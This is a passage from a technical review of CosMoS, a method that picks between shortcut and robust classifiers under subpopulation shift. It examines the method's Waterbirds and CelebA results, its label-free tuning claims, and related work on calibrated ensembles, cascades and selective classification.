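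LISA and ERM have the same average accuracy and regret on Waterbirds to two decimal places, though their standard errors differ slightly. The match is unexplained, but a copying error seems likely. Yao and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% for LISA on this dataset, so their model must have averaged at least that over the groups, compared with 87.22% here. The best base classifiers also average 93.17% in the calculation above, while choosing between ERM and JTT gives only 92.6%, so a third model must have beaten both on at least one group, and LISA is the obvious candidate. If LISA was really better than the printed figures, the cluster variant's gain over the best single model on Waterbirds could be smaller than 1.8 points.

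### Cluster size

Chen and colleagues varied the average number of inputs per cluster. They don't name the dataset beside these results, but the figures for averages of 1 and 50 match those for Waterbirds.

| Average cluster size | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90.36 | 91.55 | 91.65 | 91.97 | 91.72 | 91.98 | 91.78 |
| Average regret | −2.81 | −1.48 | −1.60 | −0.66 | −0.74 | −0.39 | −0.82 |

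Clusters of five provide most of the gain in accuracy. At sizes of 20 and above, the differences are about as large as the noise, so the untuned choice of 50 was safe and didn't give CosMoS its best score.

Chen and colleagues expected very large clusters to do worse because they can combine groups that need different models. The small drop at a cluster size of 500 is weak evidence for this. Regret is also a poor way to detect the problem, since a cluster can't combine groups when the test set contains only one group. The 642 waterbirds over land would form only one or two clusters at that size, so the method would choose a model for nearly the whole group at once. Accuracy on the mixtures alone would be more informative.

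### Choosing settings without labels

Chen and colleagues also used CosMoS to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. They took six JTT models trained on Waterbirds with different learning rates and weight penalties, ran CosMoS on each test set, and picked the model it assigned to the most images. For each group, that model had the highest accuracy or close to it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from six models on one dataset, and testing each group alone is the easy case for the method.

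Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, CosMoS is the first method to tune hyperparameters without labels from the target data. As a general claim this is wrong. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, proposed one for domain adaptation, where a model trained on one kind of data adapts to another, and compared it with several older methods. One of those, from Morerio and colleagues, picks the settings whose model has the lowest entropy on the target data, which is close to the principle behind CosMoS. Chen and colleagues may have been the first to do this for robust classifiers under subpopulation shift, but they don't limit their claim to that case.

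Saito and colleagues found that low entropy was often useful for choosing a model but could favour one that was confidently wrong. In a small artificial example, a badly adapted model moved many target points into the wrong class with high confidence. Their alternative measures whether each target example has many close neighbours in the model's outputs, on the assumption that nearby examples share a class. CosMoS makes a similar assumption when it averages confidence over clusters, but its clusters come from a separate pretrained network.

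The broader claim that CosMoS needs no group labels holds only for the selection step. Chen and colleagues criticise earlier work for quietly relying on labelled target data to tune hyperparameters, but they reused JTT settings that Liu and colleagues had tuned using group labels. Liu and colleagues also used the labels to tune ERM and decide when to stop training, so the shortcut model in the comparison probably benefited from them too.

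These labels matter a great deal. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6%, below ERM's 47.2%. Switching to a robust model like that for blond men would not help CosMoS. But few labels may be enough. On Waterbirds, JTT did just as well with a tenth of the validation set (119 labelled images), though its worst-group accuracy dropped to 76.0% with half that number.

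The hyperparameter experiment suggests that researchers could avoid group labels altogether by training JTT with many settings and using CosMoS to choose among the resulting models. Chen and colleagues didn't use this procedure for their main comparison. It would be a harder test than the one with six models, because the candidates would also have to vary in the number of first-stage passes and repetitions, and some would be poor models that might still make very confident predictions.

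## Related findings and the paper's reception

Chen and colleagues gave the NeurIPS 2023 workshop version the subtitle "When to Take Shortcuts in Spurious Settings" and kept essentially the same abstract. Neither Chen's July 2025 CV nor Chen's homepage as of June 2026 lists a later conference or journal version.

The paper has drawn little visible response. One citation aggregator counted three citations in April 2026. None of the studies below was designed to test CosMoS, but several examine the same ideas under other names, and two came out before it.

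### Relearning what the shortcut means

Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, also want to use spurious features, but they don't keep the classifier that learned to use them in training. They distinguish stable features, whose relationship with the label is the same everywhere, from unstable features, whose relationship with it varies. Their algorithm works out what the unstable features mean in each new setting, using unlabelled test data:

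1. A calibrated model that uses only stable features assigns a pseudo-label to every test input.
2. A new classifier learns to predict these pseudo-labels from the unstable features.
3. A formula corrects this classifier's output for mistakes in the pseudo-labels.
4. The algorithm combines the two models by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the label's overall frequency.

With two classes, the correction in step 3 is

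Pr(Y = 1 | U) = (Pr(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

where U is the unstable feature, Ŷ is the pseudo-label, and ε₀ and ε₁ are the fractions of each class that get the right pseudo-label. Suppose the pseudo-labels are right for 75% of each class, and 70% of red objects get pseudo-label 1. The formula gives (0.70 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 0.9, so red is much better evidence for class 1 than the pseudo-labels suggested. The algorithm can estimate ε₀ and ε₁ without true labels, from the stable model's calibrated probabilities.

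Eastwood and colleagues prove that, given enough unlabelled data, this method recovers the best possible predictor under two main conditions. The stable features must provide some information about the label in the test data, and the stable and unstable features must be independent once the label is known. Without this independence, the pseudo-labels' mistakes could depend on the unstable features, and the new classifier would learn those mistakes.

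In one synthetic experiment, the stable feature matched the label 75% of the time. The unstable feature matched it 95% and 70% of the time in two training settings, but only 10% of the time in the test setting. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) scored 9.9%. The stable model scored 74.7%, and relearning the unstable feature raised this to 89.2%, close to the 90% maximum. The gains were smaller on real images. Relearning added two to three points on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

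CosMoS can't make this kind of gain because its shortcut classifier is fixed. When a background cue reverses, CosMoS can at best avoid the classifier that relies on it, whereas relearning makes the reversed cue useful. But the guarantee wouldn't cover the single-group test sets on which CosMoS does well. If every bird in a test set is a waterbird, no feature can be informative about the label.

### A pessimistic rule

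Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, put several small classifiers, called experts, on top of BERT. A router weights the experts' predictions for each input, and a penalty during training favors sending different inputs to different experts, so that the experts pick up different cues. When a shortcut may have stopped working, Honda and colleagues ignore the router and combine the experts pessimistically, scoring each label by the lowest probability any expert gives it and choosing the label with the highest score.

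The pessimistic rule can choose a different label from the most confident expert. Suppose one expert gives "entailment" a probability of 0.90, "neutral" 0.09 and "contradiction" 0.01, while another gives them 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. The most confident expert chooses "entailment". The pessimistic rule takes the lowest probability for each label (0.05, 0.09 and 0.01) and chooses "neutral", which has the highest of the three.

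Honda and colleagues trained this model on MultiNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which relying on shared words gives wrong answers. The pessimistic rule raised accuracy on HANS from 59.4% to 67.2%, compared with 63.6% for simple averaging, but lowered it on ordinary MultiNLI data from 84.4% to 81.0%. They needed no examples of the shifted data to choose their settings, which is an advantage over most robust training. When they tuned JTT under the same restriction, it scored only 57.3% on HANS.

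With two labels, however, the pessimistic rule and the most confident expert always agree. Let p be an expert's probability for label 1. The pessimistic rule chooses label 1 when the lowest p exceeds one minus the highest p. This happens exactly when every p is above 0.5, or when the highest p is further above 0.5 than the lowest is below it. In both cases the most confident expert also chooses label 1.

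Another of Honda and colleagues' experiments therefore also tests the CosMoS rule of using the most confident expert for each input, although without the calibration step. The task was to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. On PAWS, a test set where shared words are misleading, the rule raised accuracy from 34.9% to 55.7%, compared with 47.0% for averaging. But 55.7% is only a little better than guessing, and accuracy on ordinary data fell from 91.4% to 83.8%.

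Ideally, a user would apply the rule only after a shift. Honda and colleagues suggest detecting one by monitoring the router's penalty, which can be calculated without labels. The penalty averaged 0.003 on the ordinary paraphrase data and 0.329 on PAWS. On a fact-checking dataset, the change was much smaller and in the opposite direction, so the penalty isn't a reliable signal on every dataset.

### Confidence where the shortcut fails

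The Stanford AI Lab article on classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low summarizes *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), by Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues. They used five datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell as they raised the confidence threshold, meaning the more confident predictions in that group were more likely to be wrong. On Waterbirds, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and it gained no more than 10 points before the classifier was answering so few cases that the results became noisy.

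Their explanation uses the margin, which is the model's confidence, made negative when the prediction is wrong. For a broad class of margin distributions, accuracy rises with the threshold if the model is right on at least half of the group before any threshold is applied, and falls otherwise. For example, if margins are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, the model is right 69% of the time overall and 82% of the time when the margin is above 1 or below −1. If the mean is −0.5 instead, accuracy falls from 31% to 18%.

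This fits CelebA, where Liu and colleagues' ERM model was wrong about most blond men. But the ERM model that Chen and colleagues used on Waterbirds was right well over half the time on each minority group, so its confidence should usually give some indication of whether it is right, even on those groups.

The result is a serious warning for CosMoS, but it doesn't carry over directly because CosMoS compares two models' confidence with each other, not one model's confidence with a threshold. A shortcut classifier that is 85% confident in a wrong answer does no harm if the robust classifier is 90% confident in the right one. Confidence performed worst on CelebA in the abstention tests, yet the cluster variant of CosMoS reduced regret most on that dataset. So the more confident model was probably the more accurate one for most of the CelebA groups, even if the shortcut classifier's confidence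 was misleading on its own.

Jones and colleagues also found that abstaining improved accuracy more evenly across groups when they trained classifiers with group DRO to perform similarly on every group. A robust classifier's confidence may therefore be more informative on minority groups than a shortcut classifier's, but CosMoS weights the two classifiers' confidence equally.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, analyse the comparison between two models more directly. In a cascade, a model that needs little compute answers first, and if its confidence is low, it passes the input to a model that needs more. They prove that the best rule passes an input on when the second model's probability of being right exceeds the first model's by more than a set penalty for using the second model. If the penalty is zero, the rule is to use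 the model that is more likely to be right. Replacing these unknown probabilities with the models' confidences gives the per-input rule in CosMoS. The replacement is justified if the confidences are close to the true probabilities.

Their experiments support comparing both models' confidences when one model is a specialist. They paired a small general image classifier with a larger one trained on every dog image in ImageNet but only 2% or 4% of the other images. A rule that used only the general model's confidence sent the specialist many images that weren't dogs. Comparing the two confidences gave clearly better accuracy, but it added little when the second model had trained on all the images.

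This is encouraging for CosMoS, but a dog specialist is likely to have low confidence on other animals because it was trained on few of them, while a shortcut classifier may have high confidence on a waterbird in a forest. Jitkrittum and colleagues also tested a distribution shift by training on common and rare classes and testing on equal numbers of each. In that test, a rule trained on labelled examples to predict when only the second model would be right did better than a rule based on the first model's confidence. The shift changed class frequencies and involved no misleading cue, so the result is only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

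### Missing and reversed cues

The closest precedent for CosMoS is probably *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, by Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022). They also start with a standard model and a robust one and try to combine their strengths. They choose each model's temperature so that its average confidence matches its accuracy on held-out data like the training data, then average the two models' probabilities. With two classes, this is the same as using the more confident model for each input, so their ensemble differs from the per-input variant of CosMoS only in calibration. Chen and colleagues cite neither this paper nor the one by Jones and colleagues, which is surprising given how relevant both are to the method.

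Across 11 natural distribution shifts, the results were very good:

| Model | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The ensemble beat both models in both columns. Kumar and colleagues expected this when a shift weakens or removes the shortcut. In one of their examples, a model learns to recognise bears from photographs of black bears and sloth bears, and may come to rely on the sloth bear's shaggy mane. Brown bears and polar bears have no such mane, so the standard model has little evidence to use and the robust model determines the ensemble's answer.

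A reversed cue harms the ensemble more than a missing one. Suppose the robust model's logits favour the right class by 1. If the cue is missing and the standard model's margin is 0, the margins sum to 1 and the ensemble is right. If the cue points to the wrong class and the standard model's margin is −2, they sum to −1 and the ensemble is wrong. Kumar and colleagues predicted that the ensemble's accuracy would fall between the two models' accuracies when the cue is reversed, and confirmed this on three artificially constructed shifts.

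The minority groups in Waterbirds have reversed cues by design, so they are a hard case for this kind of combination. The per-input variant's average scores on Waterbirds and CelebA fall between those of ERM and the best robust model, although these averages also include majority groups.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that, for data like the training data, adding the two models' logits is at least as accurate as any other way of combining their outputs, including choosing by confidence. The proof assumes that both models are calibrated, the classes are equally common, and the outputs are independent given the label. The result doesn't apply to the cluster variant because it uses more than the two outputs, which is another reason to think that the clusters are the more original part of CosMoS.

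Later work has continued to use a model's uncertainty to decide how much to rely on it. *DaWin* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2024) mixes the weights of two versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. One version is fine-tuned on ImageNet. For each image, the version with lower entropy gets a larger share of the mixture. In a pilot study that used the true labels to set the proportions, average accuracy on five shifted test sets was 60.6%, against 51.0% for a fixed mixture. That overstates the potential, because each image's label helped to choose the model that classified it. With entropy instead of labels, the method improved accuracy on shifted data by 4.5% over the most competitive baseline.

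Oh and colleagues also use clustering, but they group images by their mixing proportions to save computation, whereas Chen and colleagues cluster to reduce noise in confidence. Oh and colleagues' tests include changes such as replacing photographs with sketches, so they provide little evidence about reversed shortcuts.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another, and that some of these benchmarks don't measure performance meaningfully. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. For someone working with text, CosMoS's result on MultiNLI should therefore count for more than its three better results on images.

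### Chen's related projects

*Project and Probe*, which has the same five authors as CosMoS, appeared at ICLR 2024. Its method learns a diverse set of features and then adapts to a new setting using a small amount of data from that setting, whereas CosMoS uses no labelled target data.

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), on which Chen was a joint first author, addresses how reliable a model's confidence is. Training language models on human feedback often makes their probabilities less well calibrated, and the paper's method corrects this afterwards while keeping the performance gains.

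*Adapt On-the-Go* (2025), by Chen and other researchers, applies an idea similar to model selection to robots. As the situation changes, their method chooses at each timestep among behaviours the robot has already learned.
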